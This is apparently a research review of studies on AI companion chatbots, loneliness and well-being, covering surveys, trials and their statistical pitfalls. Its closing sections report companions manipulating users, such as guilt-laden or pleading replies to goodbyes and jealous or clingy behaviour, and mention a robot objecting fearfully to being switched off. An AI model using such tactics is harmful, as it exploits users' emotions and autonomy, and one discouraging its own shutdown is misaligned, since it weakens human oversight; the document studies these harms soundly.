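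Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), an announcement of the study, reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks. The published coefficients for intensity show the opposite, with one standard deviation of extra intensity associated with well-being 0.36 points higher among people with small networks and 0.14 points higher among people with large ones. The researchers describe the same result as a weaker link between offline friends and well-being among intensive users.

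### What predicts loneliness among regular users

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) focused on loneliness in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*. They surveyed 404 adults, nearly all American, who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Most used Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika, and 78% had sessions of half an hour or less. Companionship made up only 12% of the reasons people gave for starting.

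The length of chatbot sessions correlated only weakly with loneliness, at 0.10, so the two shared about 1% of their variation. Frequency of use had no clear relationship with loneliness.

Liu and colleagues then built a regression model that explained 49.6% of the variation in loneliness. The coefficients are in standard deviations, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
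| Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed) | 0.36 |
| Size of social network | −0.32 |
| Problematic chatbot use | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 |
| Session length | 0.06 (not significant) |

The model predicts loneliness mostly from personality and social life, which are linked to loneliness whether or not a person has ever used a chatbot. The factor most specific to chatbots is problematic use, which includes losing control over use and feeling bad without access. Lonely people may be more prone to problematic use, or it may make people lonelier.

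The small coefficient for session length does not prove that long sessions are harmless. Long sessions might leave people less time for friends, and losing touch with friends might make them lonely. A model that compares only people with equally large social networks would not capture this harm, because it holds network size constant.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether longer sessions were linked to more loneliness through problematic use. They found a statistically significant but tiny effect of 0.018 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that long sessions lead to problematic use, which then leads to loneliness, but they could not check that order with the survey.

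### Seven groups that overlap

The same researchers divided their respondents into seven groups with k-means clustering, a method that puts each person in the group whose average answers are closest to their own.

| Group | Share | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 15% | Average | High |
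| Lonely moderate users | 14% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Average to low | Low |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Minimal | Average |

Some of the names are misleading, since the "lonely light" and "socially challenged frequent" users both had about average frequency of use.

Liu and colleagues emphasise the contrast between two groups that both scored high on problematic use. The fulfilled dependent users had adequate social lives and below-average loneliness, while the lonely moderate users were lonely and had few contacts. They describe the two groups' usage as similar, although the fulfilled group had clearly longer sessions. The comparison suggests that people who score high on problematic use are not always lonely.

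The seven groups overlap. Silhouette scores, which range from −1 to 1, measure how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other one. The average was −0.04, so the typical person was about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. The groups are better read as rough descriptions of common combinations than as distinct types of people.

### Users compared with non-users

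In autumn 2023, Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues surveyed 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland about "chatbot friends" such as Replika for *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (2025). Unlike Zhang's and Liu's teams, they included people who didn't already use chatbots. The share who used a chatbot friend ranged from 9% in Ireland to 18% in Italy.

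Users reported more psychological distress than non-users in all six countries, after adjustment for background factors such as age. They also reported more loneliness in France, Germany, Italy and Poland. The survey could easily have missed a difference in loneliness in Ireland, where the sample included only about 51 users. A small number of users is a less convincing explanation for Finland, which had about 134.

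Users and non-users met other people face to face about equally often, according to Dolan's *Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (2025). This counts against the idea that users have withdrawn from company, though a person can see colleagues every day and still have nobody to confide in.

### How latent profile analysis works

Most of these results describe how two answers relate across a whole sample. Sahandi and Banks instead reanalysed Banks's survey of 467 people who use AI socially to find which combinations of answers occur together in the same person. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers.

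The method assumes that the sample is a mixture of hidden groups, called profiles, each with its own typical scores. A computer estimates the size and average scores of each profile, and then the probability that a given person belongs to it:

probability of profile A = (size of A × fit with A) / (sum of size × fit for all profiles)

"Fit" is how common a person's scores would be within a profile. Suppose two equally large profiles have average closeness scores of 3 and 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5 is about 4.5 times as common in the second profile as in the first, so a person with that score has a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%, of belonging to the second. K-means would assign the person to the second profile without giving a probability.

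Sahandi and Banks used five measures. Two were the factors in Banks's machine companionship scale, Eudaimonic Exchange (a rewarding and meaningful give-and-take) and Connective Coordination (a sense of togetherness and bonding). The other three were practical motives, belief that the AI can have feelings, and how much people saw the AI as overlapping with themselves.

Sahandi and Banks compared solutions with one to nine profiles. The BIC, a common index that balances fit against the number of profiles, clearly favoured six (6,784, against 6,986 for five, where lower is better). They still chose five because the sixth split existing groups without adding a new kind of relationship, so the number of profiles is partly a judgement about what is useful.

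### The five profiles

The table lists the profiles from the closest relationships to the most distant. All scores are averages on seven-point scales.

| Profile | Share | Connective Coordination | Practical motives | Belief that AI has feelings | Relatedness need satisfaction | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.69 | 6.95 | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.46 | 6.23 | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
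| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.28 | 5.21 | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.87 | 5.40 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.57 | 4.56 | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |

Practical motives were strongest in the closest relationships, so people who feel bonded to a chatbot usually find it useful as well.

No profile averaged above 4, the midpoint, on belief that the AI has feelings. Even the intimate-bonded group averaged 3.94, so people can apparently feel very close to an AI without being convinced that it feels anything. But a group in which everyone is unsure could have the same average as one split between firm believers and firm sceptics.

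The profiles look more like levels on a single scale than separate types, because most of the scores rise together. Latent profile analysis can divide a continuous range into groups even when no natural boundaries exist. Sahandi and Banks also interpret the profiles as positions on a continuum.

### Why the 34% may be partly built in

The profiles explained 34% of the variation in relatedness need satisfaction, the feeling of being close to and cared for by others, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet a person's immediate relational needs without resolving their wider disconnection from people.

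Part of the contrast may come from the questions. To measure relatedness need satisfaction, Banks asked how interacting with the AI influenced people's feelings of closeness and care. The profiles were based partly on statements that the connection with the AI "involves mutual care" and "is a strong bond", and on a picture of how far the self and the AI overlap. The two sets of questions are about nearly the same experience, so someone who reports a caring bond with an AI will probably also report that it makes them feel close and cared for, even if it has done nothing for their life as a whole.

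The loneliness questions instead asked how often in the past two weeks people had lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated, without mentioning AI. They overlap much less with the questions used to create the profiles.

Nobody can tell from these data how much of the 34% comes from this overlap. Researchers could find out by asking separately how close people feel to their friends and family. If the profiles explained much less of those answers, the 34% would mostly reflect the relationship with the AI. Ratings from a friend or partner would be a stricter test, since they would not depend on the user's mood or answering habits.

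The loneliness results also need caution. The intimate-bonded group was the least lonely, but it had only about 30 members, and loneliness did not fall steadily from one profile to the next. The analysis also left out Banks's second sample, in which companionship and loneliness were unrelated.

These findings conflict less with the Character.AI findings than they seem to. Zhang's team compared people who wanted companionship with people who wanted something else. Everyone in Banks's sample already used AI socially, and the profiles differed largely in how rewarding and close people found the relationship. People may seek companionship because they are unhappy, while those who are happier, or whose companion suits them, describe the relationship more warmly.

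### Three explanations for the same correlation

When companion users turn out to be lonelier or less satisfied than others, as in the Gallup survey of young people, there are three basic explanations:

- Lonely people seek companions. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the supposed result comes first.
- Companions make people lonelier, for instance by taking time away from friends.
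- A third factor, such as a divorce or an anxious personality, leads to both loneliness and companion use. This is called confounding.

Researchers cannot use one survey to distinguish between them, as this invented example shows. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people and find that 40 of 100 companion users are lonely (40%), compared with 180 of the 900 others (20%). Each of the following histories would produce those numbers.

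| Explanation | What happened before the survey |
|---|---|
| Lonely people seek companions | Of 220 lonely people, 40 started using a companion, as did 60 of the 780 who were not lonely. Nobody's loneliness changed. |
| Companions worsen loneliness | 100 people started using a companion, of whom 20 were already lonely. Another 20 became lonely because of it. |
| A third factor drives both | 200 people moved to a new city. Of these, 70% became lonely and 50 people started using a companion. Of the 800 who stayed, 10% were lonely and 50 used a companion. Within each group, users were no lonelier than non-users. |
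| Companions help, but lonely people seek them | 100 people started using a companion, of whom 60 were lonely. It helped 20 of them to stop feeling lonely. |

In the last history, loneliness leads people to use companions (reverse causation), and the companions then make them less lonely. Users can still be twice as likely as others to be lonely.

The explanations predict different results in studies that go beyond a single survey. If lonely people seek out companions, loneliness should predict who starts using them. If companions cause harm, loneliness should grow after people start using them, and grow more than among similar people who don't. If moving to a new city explains both loneliness and companion use, the link between them should disappear when researchers compare people who have all just moved. A randomised experiment should show a difference in loneliness only if companions affect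 it.

A third factor left out of a statistical adjustment can produce a misleading correlation, even if its effect is modest. In Liu and colleagues' data, neuroticism correlated with loneliness at 0.53. If it also correlated with session length at only 0.19, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.10 (0.53 × 0.19) between session length and loneliness, which is the size of the correlation they found. Zhang's team adjusted for age, gender and relationship status, but not for neuroticism.

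Adjustment can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. They should adjust for a small social network if it led people to use a chatbot, but not if it resulted from time spent with one. A survey that measures network size and chatbot use at the same time does not show which came first.

Zhang's team acknowledges that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots and use them more intensely. The survey did not measure loneliness before and after chatbot use, although Stanford University's announcement states that users with small networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". Iina Savolainen, one of the researchers on the six-country study, told Dolan that chatbot use may be a response to emotional or social difficulties.

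More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A man who turns to a chatbot because he is lonely might then see his friends less and become lonelier. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study that suggests such a cycle. Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among Character.AI users whose social engagement with chatbots remained high about a year later.

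## Companion use and well-being over time and in experiments

People tend to feel less lonely right after talking to a companion chatbot, but most experiments have not found that this relief builds up over days or weeks. Over a year, Character.AI users who were still closely involved with chatbots reported slightly lower well-being than users who had started with the same level of well-being. Randomized experiments support the short-term relief, but the evidence on longer periods is still correlational.

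### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI between September 2024 and September 2025. They surveyed 439 of them again between August 2025 and May 2026, on average almost exactly a year after the first survey. Most of the other 63% could not be contacted, because about 60% of the original respondents had stopped using Prolific, the site that recruited them. Of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still reach, about 92% answered.

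People who returned for the second survey had been less happy at the start, on average, and were more often single. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes the 743 people who never came back, so the drop does not show that anyone became less satisfied. The researchers adjusted their results with a statistical model of who returned, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure.

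Closer involvement with chatbots tended to persist. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for company and confide in it later, even compared with people who had initially done both equally often. Of the 439 participants who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their later use as zero. Among the other 331, the share who described their chatbot in companionship terms rose from 52% to 66%.

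That increase comes from an open question that stayed the same in both surveys. The question about purpose changed from choosing one main use (companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity) in the first survey to rating each separately in the second, so the answers to it cannot show whether companionship became more common.

People's chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later, but their use at the time of the second survey was associated with it. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use in the second survey had well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower than their earlier answers would predict, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The result was similar for companionship use (0.06) when researchers identified it from people's own descriptions. When they used the purpose question instead, the association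 was the same size but not statistically significant.

### How mediation analysis works

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower well-being mainly to less time with other people. They base this on mediation analysis, which splits an association into the part that runs through a third factor, called the mediator, and the part that does not.

Suppose that each extra hour a day with a chatbot goes with half an hour less with other people (a = −0.5). Suppose also that, among people who use chatbots equally, each extra hour with others goes with well-being 0.2 points higher (b = 0.2). The part that runs through human contact is:

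indirect effect = a × b = −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1

If each extra hour with a chatbot is associated with a total difference of −0.3 points, and human contact accounts for −0.1 of that, or a third, then the direct effect is the remaining −0.2.

In the Character.AI data, more intense use was associated with less time with other people (a = −0.17), and more time with other people was associated with higher well-being (b = 0.14), both in standard deviations. The product of a and b is about −0.02, compared with a direct effect of −0.06, so time with other people accounts for less than a third of the association between intensity of use and well-being. The proportions are about the same for companionship and self-disclosure.

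This does not fit the researchers' statement that lower contact "mainly explained" the link. They point out that the direct effect was no longer statistically significant once they included human contact, but it had shrunk only from −0.08 to −0.06, and an effect can lose significance without disappearing. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the direct effect of intensity was −0.11 and clearly significant.

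The product a × b measures a causal effect only under strong assumptions. Chatbot use must reduce human contact rather than the reverse, human contact must raise well-being rather than the reverse, and no unmeasured factor may affect any two of the three. Depression could easily violate the last assumption. A depressed person may stay at home, use the chatbot more and feel worse, which would make a × b negative even if the chatbot had not replaced any human contact.

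The order of events is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey. More involved users spent less time with others than less involved users did, but the researchers could not tell whether they had cut back or had always spent little time with others.

More frequent surveys can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In the 12-month study that suggested a cycle between the two, researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months, according to 404 Media, and found that people who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. Even so, another event, such as a divorce halfway through the year, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

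### Relief after 15 minutes

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers choose at random who talks to a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2023 experiment that randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. Some talked to a chatbot they knew was a chatbot, and others to one that posed as a person. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

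| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot that they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot was clearly better than sitting alone with no device, but its advantage over YouTube could be due to chance. The published figures imply a gap of 3.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly five points.

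The researchers describe the chatbot as "on par" with talking to another person. The average improvements were almost the same, but with about 50 people in each group, the true difference could have been six or seven points in either direction. The other person was a stranger, a fellow paid participant whom people had no reason to expect to meet again.

The chatbot that posed as a person had the largest effect, but this comparison is weaker because the researchers kept only the 37% of its users who believed the deception. Those users may also have been easier to comfort than the ones who doubted it. Across all the groups, the researchers analysed only 227 of their 601 recruits, and most of those they excluded (305) had misunderstood a question about the study. They report similar results when they included people who had misunderstood it.

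### Relief over a week

A year later, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the relief from loneliness would last. They asked one group to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and a comparison group only to report their loneliness each day. The chatbot ran on a newer model and remembered earlier conversations. In all, 314 chatbot users and 362 people in the comparison group completed the week.

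Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chatbot session and 30.7 after it. It fell after sessions on all seven days, most on the first. After their sessions, chatbot users were also less lonely than the comparison group, but the difference was statistically significant on only four days.

Most of the relief had gone by the next session. The comparison group's average was between 33 and 37 on the three days for which the researchers report it in the text, so chatbot users were about as lonely before a session as people who had not used a chatbot. Loneliness declined gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among chatbot users. The researchers call the reductions "momentary" in the abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026).

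More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), perhaps because the chatbot group's daily task took about 20 minutes instead of one or two. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts, so it is less likely that the chatbot looked more helpful because people who disliked it had left.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with two less personal assistants and concluded that chatbots relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. This conclusion also rests on a mediation analysis. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not randomly assign the feeling of being heard, so people whose mood improved for some other reason may have rated the chatbot as a better listener.

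### Texting a chatbot or another student

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting an unfamiliar first-year student or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in on people like a caring friend.

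Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Those who texted Sam, the chatbot, ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal. But they reported less negative mood after chatting than the journal writers did after writing, so Sam seems to have improved their mood on the day without making them less lonely two weeks later.

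Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also become a friend or pass on a party invitation. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students who texted a person exchanged contact details at the end.

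The comparison with human partners was not quite even, because students in the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and some of the benefit may have come from that meeting. De Freitas (2026) adds in a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. De Freitas co-authored the experiments that found a chatbot as helpful as a stranger, and so has a stake in this question, but both objections are reasonable. They affect the comparison with human partners more than the finding that Sam was no better than a one-sentence journal.

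Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so they had little room to improve. A campus also offers many other chances to meet people. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, said companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games. The games control for the routine of a daily task on a screen, which the week-long study did not control for.

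The study found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but it was too small to rule out modest effects. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a much lower chance of detecting the 0.2 that De Freitas and colleagues found after single sessions.

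Some participants thought that Replika had affected their social lives. Those who wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact could be good or bad, because Guingrich and Graziano measured how far each answer was from neutral. Someone who found Replika very harmful got the same score as someone who found it very helpful. This part of the study is also correlational, because it did not randomly assign participants to see Replika as humanlike.

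According to De Freitas's review, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the trial. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who download Replika because they want one may find it harder to give up.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked).

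All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare different ways of using it but not the effect of using it with that of using no chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people, but the researchers could not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of holidays or the season.

Differences between the groups were small. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03). People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These differences in loneliness are tiny whether the coefficients are in points on the 1-to-4 scale or in standard deviations.

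Even these figures don't isolate the effect of random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT, and that time depended partly on which version people were assigned. People used the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If longer use makes people lonelier, the adjustment removes that harm from the estimate and makes the voice look better than it is.

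The trial's most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier and spent less time with others, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. They were also more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, with daily averages ranging from one minute to 28, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier because of the breakup, and adjusting for starting scores would not account for that.

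The result therefore has the same weakness as a correlation in an ordinary survey, although it comes from a randomised trial. To test the effect of heavy use properly, researchers would have to assign some people to an hour of use a day and others to five minutes.

### Six weeks with a wellness companion

In the most favourable of the longer trials, the chatbot encouraged people to spend time with others. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as journaling, taking a walk or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, they randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

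Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, slightly faster among students with the app. Those students also did better on positive mood, belonging, resilience and mindfulness. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups. By the sixth week, the gap in positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations. This effect was modest, and most students used the app for only five to 20 minutes a week.

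The individual results are statistically fragile. Of the 11 outcomes in the main table, eight reached significance, with p-values from 0.013 to 0.040. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the app had no effect. A strict correction for 11 tests would require a p-value below 0.0045, and none is that low. But chance alone would rarely produce eight significant results out of 11, all favouring the app, unless the outcomes overlap heavily, as some of these do.

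A waiting list is also a weak comparison. As Cachia and colleagues acknowledge, students with the app may have answered more cheerfully because they knew they were receiving help. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the activities. A student who feels closer to classmates after complimenting several of them might have felt the same after following a printed list of suggestions.

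Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers without such ties led recruitment and data collection.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Researchers cannot easily assign people to use a companion for a year, so Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, ran a quasi-experiment using Reddit. In this kind of study, researchers compare people before and after an event without controlling who experiences it.

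They identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on the main Replika forum and collected their Reddit posts for a year before and a year after they first posted on any Replika forum. They did the same for three comparison groups:

- people who posted on forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini
- people who posted on forums about voice assistants such as Alexa
- people who posted about films or cute animals and not about AI assistants, each of whom received a random "start date" similar to those of the Replika users

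Replika users may have differed from all of these people before they started using the app. To make the groups more alike, Yuan and colleagues used earlier posts to estimate how likely each person was to become a Replika user. This estimate, called a propensity score, was based on how often people posted, which words they used and how often they expressed distress. They then compared people with similar scores and dropped those without a good match, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group.

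Finally, they compared changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If the share of posts expressing loneliness rises from 1% to 2% among Replika users and from 1% to 1.4% among similar people, the estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points. The table gives the actual estimates, which were all statistically significant.

| Language in posts | Compared with users of other chatbots | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people not posting about AI |
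|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Focus on other people | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

The increases in distress are small in absolute terms but consistent across very different comparison groups. The same people also wrote more about other people, which does not suggest they had lost interest in human company.

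Difference-in-differences removes the influence of stable traits, such as an anxious personality, but not of events around the time someone joins a Replika forum. A person may join because of a bereavement and write sadder posts for months, as they would have even if they had never used Replika. It is also uncertain when each person started using the app, since people may use it for a long time before posting about it.

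The company removed erotic roleplay from Replika in early 2023, during the study. De Freitas's review describes more sadness and more signs of poor mental health in users' Reddit posts afterwards. Some of the increase that Yuan and colleagues found may therefore reflect distress at losing a familiar companion rather than the effect of having one.

Joining a forum where others discuss loneliness may also lead people to write more about their own. The software that Yuan and colleagues used to classify posts detects the language of loneliness, so it could detect an increase even if people felt no worse.

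### How short-term relief and long-term harm can both occur

In the trials, relief was clearest when researchers asked about loneliness immediately after a session.

| Trial | Length | When researchers measured loneliness | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Just before and after | Fell by about 7 points out of 100 |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Just before and after each session | Fell by about 6 points each time, with no build-up |
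| Li | 2 weeks | Before the trial and on day 15 | No better than a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Days 1, 7, 14 and 21 | No clear difference from word games |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Start and end | Fell slightly, with no chatbot-free group |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Every two weeks | Fell slightly faster than on a waiting list |

A chatbot could comfort someone every evening while their life slowly got worse. For example, a man's loneliness might be 40 out of 100 before he talks to the chatbot and 34 afterwards, with the relief wearing off overnight. If he also began to turn down invitations because he had someone to talk to at home, his usual level might rise by one point a month. After a year, he would start each evening at 52, and the chatbot would still bring him down to 46. He would be right that it helps him every time, but he would be lonelier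 after talking to it than he was before talking to it a year earlier.

A user's loneliness could fall by six points during a chatbot session and still rise by 12 over a year. Researchers who questioned him before and after the session would record the improvement, those who surveyed him a year apart would record the deterioration, and both would be correct. The chatbot might have caused the rise over the year, but so might his friends moving away, in which case the chatbot would only have helped. The year-long studies cannot show which explanation is right.

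The short and long studies also involve different people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and they averaged about five minutes a day with ChatGPT. Character.AI users had chosen their app, used it for at least a month before the first survey, and typically spent longer on it. Ten minutes a day might have little effect on someone with an ordinary social life, but several hours a day could leave less time for friends.

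The studies also differ in what they compare chatbot use with. De Freitas and colleagues compared talking to a chatbot with doing nothing for 15 minutes, and doing nothing made people lonelier. Over a year, people who didn't use a chatbot would rarely do nothing instead. They might take an evening class, phone a sister or watch four hours of television, and whether a companion leaves someone better or worse off depends partly on which activity it replaces.

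## Benefits and risks of emotional reliance

Many features that make chatbots comforting could also do harm. A chatbot that answers at any hour can help someone through a bad night, but it also gives them less reason to call a friend. Experiments support some claims about these features, such as that chatbots briefly relieve loneliness and that clingy messages keep users chatting after they try to say goodbye. Most claims about lasting benefit or harm still rest on interviews and correlations.

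### What people may gain

People cannot always reach a friend when they need one, and 20% of companion users in Elon University's survey (Rainie and Husser) said AI is at times more reliable than friends or family. In trials, people felt less lonely right after talking to a chatbot, so being able to talk to one at 3 a.m. should help too. The trials did not test this directly, because researchers set how often people had to talk. Support from an app is also cheap, which Muldoon and Parke (2025) acknowledge in *Cruel companionship* even though they accuse the industry of exploiting loneliness.

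People may also reveal more to chatbots when they don't expect criticism, as some of Elon's respondents did, but this doesn't show that confiding helps them. In the Character.AI survey, the companionship users most comfortable with confiding reported lower well-being.

A third proposed benefit is practice for hard conversations. Users told Yuan and colleagues that rehearsing with a chatbot had made them more confident with people. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 US teenagers in which 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction. One autistic respondent in Elon's survey uses AI to interpret conversations and plan replies. None of this shows whether the real conversations went better, and a chatbot that agrees with everything prepares users poorly for disagreement.

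The Character.AI survey found no sign that isolated people gain the most, though they might because they have the fewest alternatives. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. The benefit to those people may have been enormous, but the study could not show what would have happened without the app.

### Dependence and displacement

Emotional dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce, or that causes distress when access ends. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes how it can develop when people share a problem, receive support and come back with the next one. In its data, emotional dependence occurred together with harm to the relationship or the user 25 times, the third-highest count of any behaviour. The count does not show which came first. One participant felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels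 like I have no one else", so loneliness may have come before the dependence.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that people can become emotionally dependent on AI without setting out to find a companion. Someone asks ChatGPT about a quarrel, gets a better answer than expected and tries it again. Because friends are less predictable, each good experience makes the person more likely to turn to the chatbot first. If this is right, researchers who study only companion apps will miss much of the dependence.

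The best evidence that design matters comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, an experiment that compared chatbots that sought a relationship with chatbots that avoided one. In all, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependence, though it falls well short of being unable to stop. The relationship-seeking chatbots produced about one extra case for every 23 people who used them. The figure was one in 11 when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

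Displacement means that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Zhang and colleagues found that more involved Character.AI users had less contact with people, but could not tell whether those users had cut back on it. De Freitas suggests that feeling responsible for a chatbot could contribute to displacement. When a companion seems distressed, its user may give it care that would otherwise go to friends or family. If so, people who feel responsible for their chatbot should withdraw from others more than people who only seek comfort from it. Researchers have not yet tested this.

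### Tracing harm from a chatbot's traits

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, offer a way to break such claims into parts. They link eight possible causes, such as commercial incentives, to 18 traits of AI companions, and link those traits to 11 kinds of harm, such as reduced autonomy. They examine four traits in detail:

- The relationship has no natural end, so users may feel guilty about leaving.
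- The company can withdraw the product, which may cause grief.
- The companion behaves like an anxious, jealous partner, which may discourage its user from seeing other people.
- The companion arouses protective feelings, so people may make sacrifices for it or resist shutting down a dangerous system.

Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful if its user would be better off without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a chatbot that acts jealous makes a widower less lonely, but one that encouraged him to see his friends would help him more. By this definition the first chatbot harms him, although a trial comparing it with no chatbot would find a benefit.

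The researchers present the links as hypotheses, and they drew some of the traits from science fiction. They cite data for a few links, including an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it objected fearfully to being turned off. The anxious, jealous trait has more evidence than most because other researchers have studied what AI companions say when people try to leave.

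### Goodbyes that keep people talking

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a test of six companion apps in which a language model played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative by the researchers' criteria, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

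The criteria for manipulation were broad enough to include remarks a friend might make. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, or described it grabbing the user's arm.

The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded with them not to leave because it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

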